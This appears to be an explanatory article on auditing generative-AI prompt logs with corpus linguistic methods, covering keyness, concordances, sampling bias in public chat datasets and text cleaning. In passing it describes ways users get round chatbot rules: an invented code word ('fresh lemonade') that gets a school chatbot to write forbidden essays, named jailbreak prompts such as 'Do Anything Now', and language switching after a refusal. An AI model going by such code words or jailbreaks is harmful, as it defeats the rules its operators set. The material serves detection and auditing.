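# Corpus linguistic methods for auditing the prompt logs of generative AI

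## What a prompt log contains and what an audit looks for

A prompt log is the stored record of what people send to a publicly available generative model, such as a chatbot or an image generator. It usually also holds the model's replies, the times and some identifier for the account. An audit is a systematic examination of such a log, by the provider or by outsiders, to find out how people use or misuse the model. The logs are difficult to audit because they are so large. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, and no staff could read even one hour's worth.

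Corpus linguistics is the study of language through counts and patterns in large collections of text, called corpora. *Agent-Driven Corpus Linguistics* (2026) describes the field as a bet that linguists should settle claims about language with evidence from corpora rather than their own intuitions. Linguists built the field's tools to study newspapers, novels and transcribed speech. Auditors use the same tools to pick out, from millions of prompts, the few hundred that a person should read.

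### The fields of a log entry

Imagine a school that gives its pupils a homework chatbot, with a rule that the chatbot does not write essays for handing in. One entry in its log might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Time | 12 May, request at 16:02:41, reply complete at 16:02:49 |
| Account | user F |
| Text | fresh lemonade about volcanoes, 300 words |
| Reply | a 300-word essay on volcanoes |
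| Model version | homework model 2.3, school instructions version 7 |
| Safety flags | none |

On a commercial service, the text field holds much more than typed words. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists spoken prompts, uploaded files, photos and shared screens as inputs, and code, images, video and the model's thinking steps as parts of replies. A word count can therefore miss almost all of a request, such as a photograph sent with only a question mark.

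Logs record time to the second, sometimes more than once per reply. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found that WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, records both when the provider created a reply and when the collecting server had received all of it. These times let an auditor date the first appearance of a word, or notice that one account sends a prompt every ten seconds through the night.

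The account field shows whether forty prompts came from one person or from forty. Public logs often have only a substitute. WildChat supplies a hashed IP address, a scrambled code computed from the user's internet address, but a whole office can share one address and one person can use several. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) discarded 3,099 codes, covering 677,000 conversations, that probably belonged to shared networks, then treated each remaining code as one user. The paper still advises caution about its user-level results.

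Replies depend on the model version and its settings. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose that operators record which version was live, which standing instructions and settings applied, and each time a guardrail intervened. If a new version refuses more often and users reword their requests in response, an auditor without the version field could mistake the effect of the new version for an independent change in how people write prompts. The proposal also allows the everyday log to hold only hashes and redacted summaries, with fuller records under stricter access. A corpus audit needs the fuller records because hashes don't preserve the words it counts.

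Safety flags are the marks that automatic classifiers leave on a message or conversation. A missing flag proves little, since *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) found many erotic and explicit prompts in the part of WildChat labelled non-toxic. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps for up to two years the conversations that its systems flag as violations, and keeps the safety scores for up to seven. An auditor studying three-year-old records may therefore find safety scores but not the conversations they refer to.

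### Who can read the log

Providers see more of the prompt logs than anyone else. Google tells users that human reviewers, some employed by outside firms, read a subset of Gemini chats, and that it keeps the reviewed chats for up to three years. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that third-party companies review millions of conversations without consent. Litigants also want the logs. The New York Times and other publishers suing OpenAI over copyright have asked a judge to punish the company for allegedly deleting ChatGPT logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

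A few outside researchers get access on the provider's terms, often without seeing any text. The HBS AI Institute at Harvard describes a study of about 1.1 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, in which language models sorted the messages and no member of the research team saw their content. According to United Nations University, the researchers ran pre-approved queries in a secure environment that returned results only for groups of 100 or more users. Under such terms, researchers can count messages by category but cannot read a word in its sentence, the step that most corpus methods lead up to.

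Nearly anyone can use the public collections. *WildVis* (2024), a free search tool, filters WildChat and a similar collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, by keyword, place or hashed address. *sharetrawl* (2026) gathers conversations that users themselves published through share links, and had 244,484 of them from nine platforms by September 2026. It is available to people who accept its conditions. Its maintainers update it weekly because, by their estimate, public chat datasets lag live traffic by six to twelve months. This delay hardly matters for studying grammar, but an auditor looking for new misuse may learn of it half a year late.

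### Three targets and their traces

Emerging misuse is a harmful or forbidden use that people have only recently taken up. At the imaginary school, pupils hear of "quizghost", an invented program that fills in online tests, and ask the chatbot how to install it. The trace in the log is a new word that never appeared before a certain day. Comparing the log with older text finds such words almost automatically, but it finds the name of a new film just as easily. People can also describe a new misuse in existing words, which leaves no such trace.

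A coded request hides its meaning behind substitute words, spellings or symbols. Pupils who know that the chatbot refuses to write essays might agree to call an essay "fresh lemonade", having found that the chatbot will write one if the request includes a topic and a word limit. Because this code gives an existing word a new meaning, the word's frequency may barely change, particularly if it was already common, but the words used around it change.

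User intent is what a user is trying to get done, as far as an auditor can infer it from the conversation. In the weeks before exams, the same pupils may stop asking the chatbot for explanations and ask it to test them instead. Nobody is misbehaving, and no single prompt looks odd, since "test me on fractions" would be an ordinary request in any week. To see the change in the proportions of each kind of request, an auditor needs many prompts and some assurance that the two periods cover comparable users.

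### A log of twelve prompts

All three traces can fit into a very small log, from two weeks at the same school:

| Week | User | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | explain how volcanoes form |
| 1 | B | explain the water cycle in short sentences |
| 1 | C | can you explain fractions please |
| 1 | D | recipe for lemonade with two lemons |
| 1 | A | explain why volcanoes erupt |
| 1 | E | test me on volcanoes |
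| 2 | F | fresh lemonade about volcanoes, 300 words |
| 2 | G | fresh lemonade about the water cycle, 200 words |
| 2 | B | test me on the water cycle |
| 2 | C | test me on fractions |
| 2 | H | set up quizghost for my phone |
| 2 | D | does quizghost work in maths |

Before counting, the analyst splits the text into tokens, the units of the count, which are usually words. Splitting at spaces and punctuation gives 65 tokens here, 30 in the first week and 35 in the second. Analysts can choose other rules. *CLLT 'vs' Corpora and IJCL*, a half-serious comparison of three linguistics journals, lowercased all text and replaced every number with one symbol. Under that rule, "300" and "200" would be the same token, which would make a word limit easier to spot as a pattern.

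A frequency list ranks the tokens by how often they occur. "Explain" and "volcanoes" come first with four occurrences each, followed by "cycle", "lemonade", "me", "on", "test", "the" and "water" with three each. "Quizghost" occurs twice, as do "for" and "in". A reader who knew nothing about the school would notice nothing unusual in the list.

The list is more useful when compared with another. Here the second week is the target corpus (the texts under study) and the first week is the reference corpus (the texts they are compared with). "Quizghost" appears twice in the second week and never in the first, "explain" appears four times in the first week and never in the second, and "test" appears twice in the second week and once in the first. Linguists use the term keyness for how much more frequent a word is in the target corpus than in the reference corpus. Because corpora differ in size,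 they compare rates, not raw counts. For instance, *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) compares English texts written by language models with a comparable human-written corpus, and reports that the phrase "testament to" occurred 222 times per million words in the machine texts and 7 times per million in the human ones.

A large gap in rates only suggests where to look further. *Arabic Financial NLP* (2026) warns that in big collections even small differences come out as highly significant, and recommends checking how widely a word is spread. This is called dispersion, and it can be measured over texts, users or days. "Quizghost" comes from two different pupils, which is better evidence of a trend than one pupil typing it twice, though with only twelve prompts either would be weak evidence.

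"Lemonade" slips through this comparison. Two against one could be the weather. For such a word the analyst needs a concordance, a list of all its occurrences with the surrounding text:

| Before | Word | After |
|---|---|---|
| recipe for | lemonade | with two lemons |
| fresh | lemonade | about volcanoes, 300 words |
| fresh | lemonade | about the water cycle, 200 words |

Three lines are enough to show that something is wrong, since drinks are not about volcanoes and do not have word lengths. In a real log the concordance may run to fifty thousand lines, so the analyst turns to collocation, the tendency of two words to occur near each other more often than chance predicts. "Fresh" occurs twice in the log, both times directly before "lemonade". If the 65 tokens were shuffled at random, "fresh" would come directly before "lemonade" about 0.09 times on average. *CLLT 'vs' Corpora and IJCL*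 explains that the arithmetic resembles that of keyness, which measures a word's attraction to a corpus rather than to a neighbouring word.

Counts of this kind treat "test me on fractions" and "quiz me about fractions" as largely different strings. Embeddings are good at grouping such rewordings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or text so that similar meanings lie close together; *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used 384 numbers for each prompt. Embeddings are less reliable for a code word that some pupils made up last week, such as "lemonade", because the model that produces the numbers learned the word as the name of a drink.

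Two other kinds of tool analyse the same logs. A safety classifier scores each message for predefined harms, whereas corpus methods need no list of harms, but a reader must judge each unusual word. A summarise-and-cluster system, such as Anthropic's Clio (now Anthropic Insights), has a language model describe each conversation and then groups similar descriptions. It can group requests that share no words, but analysts see the model's wording instead of the users'.

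### How prompts differ from ordinary text

People write prompts to get a machine to do something, so the language of prompts differs from that of newspapers and novels, which are written for other people. In *How To Do Things With Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) annotated 2,000 English prompts from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations, half from 2023 and half from 2025. Requests and questions made up 97.7% of the earlier sample and 98.4% of the later one. Politeness markers such as "please" appeared in 16.2% of the requests in 2023 and 10.9% in 2025. Because requests and questions are so common, comparing almost any prompt log with a reference corpus of news or fiction will yield "write", "explain" and "give me" as its most distinctive words, which don't help an auditor identify misuse.

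Users also increasingly leave things unsaid. Among prompts that set the model a task, the share naming the action fell from 62.9% to 48.0%. Somebody who once typed "translate this to English" may now type "to English", which a search for "translate" would miss. Part of the fall comes from follow-up messages, which rely on earlier ones, but the share also fell among opening prompts, from 67.6% to 55.4%. As with other changes in proportions, the cause is uncertain, because ChatGPT's user base grew enormously in those two years and Šekrst and Karlić cannot tell whether the change comes from new users or from existing users changing their habits.

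Prompts can also contain pasted text, which can dominate a frequency list. When a five-word request sits above a 3,000-word contract, nearly all the words counted come from the contract. Some users paste a text without adding an instruction. Such prompts rose from 3.9% to 7.6% of requests between the two samples. Šekrst and Karlić class them as indirect requests, reasoning that the user expects the model to work out what to do. *WildSEEK* (2026), which sorts prompts by what the user wants, labels the same kind of message "No request". Both choices are defensible, but two auditors who chose differently would report different figures from the same log for what users want.

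Prompts differ enough from ordinary text that classifiers can usually tell them apart. Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish 3,000 prompts from 3,000 passages of blogs, Reddit comments and Wikipedia. Grammatical features alone gave 82% accuracy and embeddings gave 90%, compared with 50% for guessing. However, language models wrote some of the prompt collections, so these figures are a rough guide to how much live user traffic differs from ordinary text.

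Finally, some prompts may be written by a script. A program can send one template a thousand times with a single word changed, which inflates the frequency of every other word in the template even though somebody wrote it only once. *WildVis* displays a distinct cluster of WildChat conversations in which users ask for prompts to feed to Midjourney, an image generator. An analyst has to check the time and account fields to determine whether thousands of people had the same idea or a few accounts kept resending a template, because the size of the cluster is consistent with either.

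## Working out whose use the log captures

Suppose an auditor finds that 5% of the conversations in a log are about cheating in exams. That figure is true of the log, but it may not be true of students or of chatbot users in general, depending on how the conversations got into the log. Before counting anything, an auditor should therefore write down the population, the sampling frame and the exclusions. The population is the set of people or conversations the auditor wants to describe. The sampling frame is the set the auditor can draw from. The exclusions are the records that somebody removed from the frame or never put into it.

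At the school with the homework chatbot, the population might be everything pupils ask any AI system about their homework. The sampling frame might be the conversations on the school's own chatbot from 1 to 14 May, and the exclusions might be teachers' accounts and conversations that pupils deleted. Writing this out shows the main weakness, which is that homework questions a pupil asks ChatGPT on a phone at home are in the population but not in the frame.

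*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) studies how people use Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. It draws on one million conversations sampled at random from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai between 17 and 24 October 2024. It excludes business customers, customers who reach the model through its programming interface, and accounts with zero-retention agreements.

They also state that they drew conversations at random for some analyses, while for others they drew the model's replies at random and kept the conversation each reply came from. With the second method, a conversation with twenty replies is about ten times as likely to enter the sample as one with two. A word that people use mostly in long role-plays will therefore look more common in that sample than in one drawn from the same log by the first method.

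Analysts often add their own exclusions. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) started from the 1,039,785 transcripts in the first release of WildChat and kept the 478,498 in English. It then dropped conversations tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, and those that met an immediate refusal, and sampled 100,000 of the rest. These exclusions are reasonable for a study of how chatbots fail ordinary users, but they remove most of the labelled misuse, so the sample could not be reused to look for misuse.

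An auditor can easily inherit such an exclusion without noticing. WildChat-4.8M, the larger and later release, has a full version and a public one. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), the public version holds 3.2 million conversations because it omits 1.54 million toxic ones, about a third of the total.

### Who is missing from a provider's log

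Business customers are the largest group that published studies tend to leave out. OpenAI, for example, opts organisations out of data sharing by default, according to *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025). Customers of the programming interface send prompts through their own software, so a single account may represent an app with a million users, and the provider may be unable to tell those users apart. Under a zero-retention agreement, the provider doesn't keep the conversations.

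Users who opt out of having their chats used for training are usually missing only from the older records. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* gives Anthropic's retention period as thirty days for these users and five years for everyone else. ChatGPT's "Temporary Chat" mode also keeps conversations for up to thirty days for safety purposes, according to *Position* (2025). Some users delete conversations themselves, as had six of the eighteen women interviewed in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), some because of privacy concerns and some to tidy up. Eighteen people are too few to establish a rate, but if users are more likely to delete embarrassing conversations than others, the log will underrepresent them.

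No provider can close two other gaps in its logs. People can download open-weight models and run them on their own machines, where no company keeps a log. They can also split a task across services. A pupil might ask the school's chatbot for an outline on volcanoes and have another chatbot turn it into an essay, so the school's log would show only a legitimate request. Tamkin and colleagues say a basic limit of their system is that it may miss harmful behaviour that someone spreads subtly across requests to different models.

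For misuse, the worst gaps in a log are the ones people can create deliberately. If a commercial chatbot refuses a request, the user can move to a private model, and the provider's log will then contain only the failed attempt. Splitting a task across providers leaves a trace in each log, but no single provider can reconstruct the whole task.

The programming interface matters because it makes misuse easy to automate. Outside readers see less of this traffic than providers do, since Anthropic runs Clio on some of it for safety investigations and restricts the results to authorised staff. Anthropic describes some zero-retention customers as trusted organisations, so misuse may well be rare among them, but nobody can check this later because the text isn't kept. Opt-outs probably matter least for current misuse, because thirty days is long enough to notice it. They matter more to an auditor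 who learns a code word in June and wants to know whether people were already using it in January.

### How the public collections select their users

Outside researchers mostly work with public collections, and each of these attracts a particular kind of user.

| Collection | How a conversation gets in | Conversations | User messages flagged as toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, first release | A visitor accepts free access in exchange for data | 1,039,785 | 6.05% |
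| LMSYS-Chat-1M | A visitor tries out or compares models | 1,000,000 | 3.08% |
| ShareChat | A user publishes a link, and a web archive picks it up | 142,808 | 2.9% |
| InVivoGPT | A paid donor exports a complete history | about 138,000 | no comparable figure |

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected the conversations in *WildChat* by offering free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share machine learning models. Visitors needed no account but had to agree that their conversations could be published. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) guess that these users may have included technically minded people, people with little money, people in countries where ChatGPT is banned, and people who wanted to push the model towards forbidden content. After the United States, the most conversations came from Russia (15.6%) and China (10.0%),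 which fits the guess about bans.

The service also changed when Zhao and colleagues suspended the GPT-4 chatbot from July to October 2023 for budgetary reasons. A word may have become rarer that summer only because the people who came for GPT-4 had left.

LMSYS-Chat-1M covers 25 models and comes from a demonstration page for the model Vicuna and from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from anonymous models and choose the better one. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) chose WildChat over it because of this "gamified" interface. People who have come to judge models are likely to write test questions, which may have little to do with their everyday needs. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) also notes that the dataset's metadata are limited, which makes it harder for an auditor to work out who wrote what.

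For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) searched the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine for links that users of five chatbots had made public. They argue that these conversations are more natural than WildChat's because the users did not write them for a research collection. This is plausible, but selection still happens later, when users decide which conversations to publish, and the link has to appear somewhere the archive will find it. Few people would publish a conversation in which they planned a fraud. The platforms are also unevenly represented, with ChatGPT accounting for 72% of the collection and Claude for only 946 conversations.

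Of these sources, only donated histories can show most of what one person did over several years. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, paid 300 people for their histories, which the donors obtained through the right of access in European data protection law. Donors needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Nearly 95% of WildChat's 2.6 million users had just one conversation, and only 837 users would have qualified. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) similarly gathered 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It describes these users as a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to recruit and willing to share.

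Most people don't donate their chat logs. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 767 of 2,884 participants completed the study and handed over their ChatGPT histories. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared 237 people who donated their Character.AI chats with participants who did not. Donors had used the service for longer, disclosed more about themselves and were more often single, but they used it less intensively and reported lower well-being. Donors could also redact sensitive passages before uploading, which is a serious problem for an auditor of misuse, although it is hard to see how a researcher could decently deny them that option.

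Karnam and colleagues and Yan and colleagues both warn of an observer effect in WildChat: people who know that researchers will read their words may behave better than usual. Yet in the table, the same moderation tool flagged user messages in WildChat at twice the rate it did in ShareChat, whose users had no such warning. Anonymous access without an account may attract more misuse than observation deters, or people may not publish links to their worst conversations. Both effects could be present, so assuming that WildChat understates misuse is not enough to correct for the observer effect. The rates are also of little use for estimating fraud or cheating, since 88.5% of WildChat's toxic user messages are sexual.

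The differences extend to ordinary tasks. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M as well as on Claude.ai. Coding was common in all three, at 15–25% of conversations. On Claude.ai, web and mobile app development made up over 10%, and writing, research and education made up 6–10% each. WildChat had a large share of requests for Midjourney prompts. LMSYS-Chat-1M had more attempts to test the models' limits, including a large cluster that Clio titled "Generate extreme sexual, hateful, and abusive content". An auditor who treated LMSYS-Chat-1M as typical would conclude that a great many people want abusive text, but some of those users may only have been testing which model would refuse.

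### Bing Copilot and WildChat compared

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared a public collection with a provider's own log in much more detail. Microsoft's log covered conversations with Bing Copilot, the chatbot attached to its search engine, in the English-language interface from January to September 2024. To find new users, they dropped everyone who appeared in the first three months, then drew two samples from the remaining six months.

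The first sample contained about 1,000 random conversations from each day, 175,061 in total, to represent the population. The second followed individual users. Most people use a chatbot on only a few days, so a random sample of users would contain hardly any heavy ones. Hicke and Tomlinson therefore took about 250 users who were active on one day, about 250 who were active on two days, and so on up to fifty or more, for a total of 11,905 users and 812,650 conversations. They used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to sort each conversation into one of nine intents and one of thirty subject areas. They repeated the analysis on the public version of WildChat-4.8M, using only conversations before September 2024.

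The table shows how the share of each intent changed from the start to the end of the period.

| Intent | Bing Copilot | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Information lookup (simple facts) | 62.4% → 49.2% | 32.2% → 16.6% |
| Information gathering (more complex research) | 12.7% → 19.2% | 22.7% → 11.3% |
| Text generation | 6.1% → 11.6% | 22.8% → 55.3% |
| Website navigation | 5.3% → 1.7% | almost none |

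Lookup fell and text generation rose in both logs. Information gathering rose by half in Copilot but fell by half in WildChat, so two auditors with one log each would have reported opposite trends. The dates may explain some of the difference, since the WildChat data start in spring 2023 and the Copilot samples start a year later. The products surely explain some of it too, since people type "facebook" into a search engine's chatbot to get to Facebook but have no reason to do so on a Hugging Face page. The labels are also imperfect. In earlier work with very similar instructions, GPT-4 agreed only moderately with human annotators on intent (kappa 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

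Individual Copilot users changed little over their time with the chatbot. The complexity of their messages rose by 6–10% and the share of completed tasks by 0–2%. Changes across the whole population were about three times as large, and differences between light and heavy users about ten times as large. Heavy users wrote more complex prompts from their first conversations onwards. The population changed mainly because people who joined later had different habits from those who joined earlier.

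This makes the mix of light and heavy users very important, and WildChat's mix is unusual. Hicke and Tomlinson compared the WildChat and Copilot logs using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of proportions are identical and grows as they diverge. WildChat's divergence from Copilot's light users was 0.34 on intent and 0.28 on subject area. Its divergence from Copilot's heavy users was 0.26 on intent and 0.19 on subject area, so it is closer to them, though not very close. Creative writing made up 3.5% of conversations among Copilot's light users and 6.4% among its heavy users, compared with 21.6% among WildChat's light users.

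### A few users, many conversations

To study creative writing in WildChat, Gupta and colleagues had a language model label the 573,453 English conversations in its first release, and checked the labels against their own reading of 300. Requests for fiction made up 34% of the conversations, but 2% of the users in the fiction subset accounted for more than 80% of its conversations. One of these users asked for more than thirty versions of a story about a time-travelling news editor named Meredith Lexington. When the researchers kept only one conversation per user, fiction's share fell to 7.1%.

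Both figures are correct. A provider planning its computing capacity needs the 34%, because every conversation costs money, while an auditor asking what people typically want from the chatbot should start from the 7.1%.

Misuse can be just as concentrated. Zhao and colleagues counted seven jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules, many of which users had copied word for word from the internet. The most frequent, "Narotica", appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users. "Do Anything Now" appeared 2,337 times and came from 531. Ranking by occurrences puts Narotica first, even though more than twice as many users tried "Do Anything Now". These "users" are internet addresses, so the user counts are uncertain.

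Gupta and colleagues also classified 10% of the English conversations as sexually explicit. In the later public release, Hicke and Tomlinson found that adult content made up less than 1% of use among light, moderate and heavy users. The two studies used different labels, and Hicke and Tomlinson's scheme could count an erotic story as creative writing, but the removal of 1.54 million toxic conversations must explain part of the drop.

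Programs can distort a log even more than enthusiasts do. Hicke and Tomlinson called a conversation templated if at least 100 conversations began with the same 500 characters. By this definition, 39% of the conversations in the public WildChat-4.8M are templated, and they come from only 774 templates. The most common template, which occurs 200,698 times, is an instruction to play a chatty character called Zexy in a group for players of the game Blockman Go. Most of the templated traffic arrived in spikes after September 2024, so Hicke and Tomlinson ended their analysis there. Removing the templated prompts cut the spikes by more than half but still left an implausible number of users.

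A study that runs past this date needs to account for the spikes. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) analysed 37,845 WildChat conversations from Australian addresses between April 2023 and July 2025. "Self-expression", a category that includes chitchat and role play, was generally below 10% until late 2024, then rose to 34% in January 2025 and 60% in June. Ma and colleagues suggest that Australians were increasingly turning to ChatGPT for personal and reflective conversation.

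The spikes could be a more mundane explanation. Ma and colleagues describe no step for removing templated conversations, and a classifier could easily label Zexy as chitchat. Conversations labelled as greetings and chitchat averaged 1.05 turns, which is short for people who want company but consistent with a script. This does not prove that the Australian addresses were part of the spikes, but an auditor could find out by checking how many of June's conversations share their first 500 characters.

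The same study found that 61.1% of the Australian conversations were work-related, compared with 37.3% in OpenAI's global figures. Ma and colleagues also sampled WildChat conversations from four other countries, where the work-related share was 83.8% for China, 53.0% for Canada, 51.0% for the United States and 40.9% for the United Kingdom. All five countries are above the global figure, which suggests that at least some of the gap comes from WildChat and not from Australia. Ma and colleagues say that the comparison with OpenAI's figures is only descriptive, because the two sources sampled users differently.

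### Reweighting by activity level

An auditor who knows how over-represented heavy users are can correct some of the bias with arithmetic. Suppose the school asks its 1,000 pupils to donate their chatbot histories, and 100 agree, most of them heavy users. The auditor wants to know what share of all pupils have asked the chatbot to write an essay. The school's account records contain no text, but they show how many days each pupil was active.

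| Days active | Pupils in the school | Donors | Donors who requested an essay | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 600 | 10 | 1 | 6 |
| 11–25 | 300 | 30 | 6 | 1 |
| 26 or more | 100 | 60 | 30 | 1/6 |

Of the 100 donors, 37 have requested an essay, so the uncorrected estimate is 37%. The weight for each group is its share of the school divided by its share of the donors. Light users are 60% of the school and 10% of the donors, so each light donor has a weight of 6. The weighted count is 1 × 6 + 6 × 1 + 30 × 1/6 = 17, which gives a corrected estimate of 17%.

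The correction makes the estimate less precise because it now depends heavily on ten light users. If one more of them had requested an essay, the estimate would jump from 17% to 23%. A standard approximation of the effective sample size divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. The result here is 100² / 392, or about 26, so the hundred donors give roughly the precision of 26 pupils picked at random. An auditor who reports the 17% should report the effective sample size with it.

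Keeping one conversation per user, as Gupta and colleagues did, is also a form of reweighting, in which somebody with 500 conversations counts no more than somebody with one. It needs no information from outside the log, whereas weighting by activity level requires data that outsiders can rarely get, because only the provider knows how many light users it has.

### What weights cannot repair

Weighting works only if the light users in the sample resemble the light users outside it, and WildChat's do not. Based on Hicke and Tomlinson's figures, programming makes up 13.1% to 15.5% of WildChat conversations, depending on the activity group, compared with 5.1% to 8.9% in Copilot. A weighted average can't fall below the lowest of its parts, so no mixture of WildChat's light and heavy users can reproduce Copilot's figure. Identifying people by internet address has probably blurred WildChat's activity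 groups, but exact groups would not remove the overall excess of programming.

Adding more characteristics to the weighting helps less than an auditor might hope. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained a classifier to tell which of seven collections a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. They then paired up WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT (a collection of shared ChatGPT conversations), and selected subsets from each pair that matched on length and had the same proportions of tasks, topics and types of follow-up. Accuracy fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points, to between 75% and 83%, compared with 50% by chance. So most of what distinguishes the collections lies outside the categories an auditor would normally use for weighting. This is a particular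 worry for corpus methods, because the remaining differences are in the users' own words.

Weighting cannot correct for a group that is absent from the sample, because it has no members to weight. Suppose another 200 pupils never use the school's chatbot because they run a model on their own laptops. The estimate of 17% stands for 170 of the first 1,000 pupils. The share for all 1,200 could be anywhere from 14%, if none of the other 200 has a machine write essays, to 31%, if all of them do. The log cannot narrow that range, although an anonymous survey might. *The Rise of AI Companions* could model who donates and who does not because both groups had answered the same questionnaire, whereas an auditor who has only the log has no data on the people missing from it.

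People who avoid a service because it keeps a log are even harder to account for, since they may still appear in the log for other uses. Imagine that 120 of the school's 600 light users know that teachers can read the log, so they ask the school's chatbot about fractions and get their essays elsewhere. The log shows them as light users who never request essays, and reweighting multiplies each such donor by six. Counting the essays they get elsewhere, the true share among the 1,000 pupils would be 29%, but the estimate would still be 17%. More donors would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 29%.

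## Preparing the text without deleting the evidence

Raw log text is too messy to count because it mixes languages, computer code, pasted articles, misspellings and thousands of copies of the same prompt. Corpus linguists therefore clean a collection before analysing it. Routine cleaning is risky in a misuse audit because it removes odd spellings and repeated texts, which people with something to hide produce. It is safest to keep the original text, store each cleaned version beside it, and flag records instead of deleting them.

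*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026), a guide by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, bases decisions about exclusions on the goal of the analysis. A file cleaned for one study can therefore be useless for another.

### Message, conversation or account

The unit of analysis is the piece of the log that counts as one text: a message, a conversation, or everything from one account. The choice affects which patterns an auditor can see. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) examined 777,453 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and found that jailbreaks cluster in the first message, while insults and threats build up over the conversation. An auditor who read only first messages would miss much of the hostility. Averages over single messages can also hide differences between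 conversations. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) found that users' demands for evidence or corrections are concentrated in some conversations and nearly absent from others.

A logged conversation may cover several unrelated topics. Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, studied more than 1.1 million prompts from 2,626 users of ChatGPT and Gemini. They split any session of more than ten prompts wherever a longer prompt shared no uncommon word with the one before it, which produced about 395,000 "subchats". This is sensible for sorting by topic, but if a user explains a task in plain words and then switches to code words, the explanation and the code words could end up in different subchats.

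ChatGPT also exports each conversation as a branching tree, because editing a message or regenerating a reply starts a new branch. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) kept one branch per conversation, normally the one the user had open last. A misuse audit needs the other branches too. Suppose a pupil at the imaginary school types "write my essay about volcanoes", gets a refusal, and edits the message to "fresh lemonade about volcanoes, 300 words". By comparing the two branches, an auditor can work out that "fresh lemonade" is code for "write my essay".

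An auditor who stores each message with its conversation, branch and account identifiers can regroup the messages later, so the choice of unit does not have to be final.

### Language labels

Word counts only make sense within a language, so the next step is usually to label each text's language. Zhao and colleagues labelled each WildChat message separately and found 68 languages with more than 100 user prompts each.

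The tools that assign these language labels do much worse on informal writing. *DIVERS-Bench* (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025) tested eight of them. GlotLID, the best on average, scored 93.3 on professionally translated sentences and 71.8 on tweets, on a scale where 100 means no missed or wrong labels. When a sentence mixed two languages, the tools almost never named both. The best result for any language pair was 16%, for Basque and Spanish.

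Many studies then keep only the English text. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) also used a language model to remove every WildChat conversation with meaningful non-English content, including translation tasks. It studied the preferences of English-speaking users, so it lost little. In a misuse audit, the same filter would remove conversations in which users switched languages to get around a refusal. It is better to keep messages that mix languages, or whose language is uncertain, as a separate group and read a sample of them.

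### Separating the request from the pasted text

A prompt often contains far more text than its author typed. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2025), in *Show or Tell?*, developed a way to take prompts apart, using 317,373 first prompts from WildChat. They first separated requests from direct questions such as "who is the 3rd president of the U.S." They then gave every word of a request exactly one of four labels. Here is how the scheme would apply to a pupil who types "You are a newsreader. Can you summarise this article in two sentences?" and pastes a 500-word news report about a burglary:

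| Label | Meaning | Words in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Request content | The task the user wants done | summarise this article in two sentences |
| Context | Material that supports the task | the 500-word report |
| Role | A part the model should play | a newsreader |
| Expression | The remaining, reusable wording | You are; Can you |

Suppose all the pupils together typed 600 words that week, including these twelve. If the report contains "burglary" six times, the word makes up 6 of the week's 1,100 words, after none the week before. It would come near the top of a keyness list, and an auditor might conclude that pupils had become interested in burglary, although none of them typed the word.

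Checking dispersion would expose a single paste, since all six occurrences come from one account, but it would not help if 25 pupils had pasted the same report to summarise for homework. Only separating the context from the rest of the text solves that problem.

Hundreds of thousands of prompts are too many to label by hand, so Zhu and colleagues trained two language models, GPT-4o and the smaller Qwen2.5-14B, on a small batch that a person had labelled. Both models then labelled a new batch. The researchers accepted GPT-4o's version where the models agreed, and the person decided where they disagreed. After three rounds and 762 prompts, the smaller model labelled the rest. This saves labour because, after the first batch, the person reads only the disagreements, but any mistake that both models make goes into the training data unnoticed.

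The finished dataset has 211,414 requests, mainly in English, from 18,964 users. Zhu and colleagues dropped prompts that made no request, and their spam filter removed consecutive conversations that were too similar or too close together in time. An auditor who uses the scheme should apply it before any such filter, because automated misuse looks like spam and the filter could remove it.

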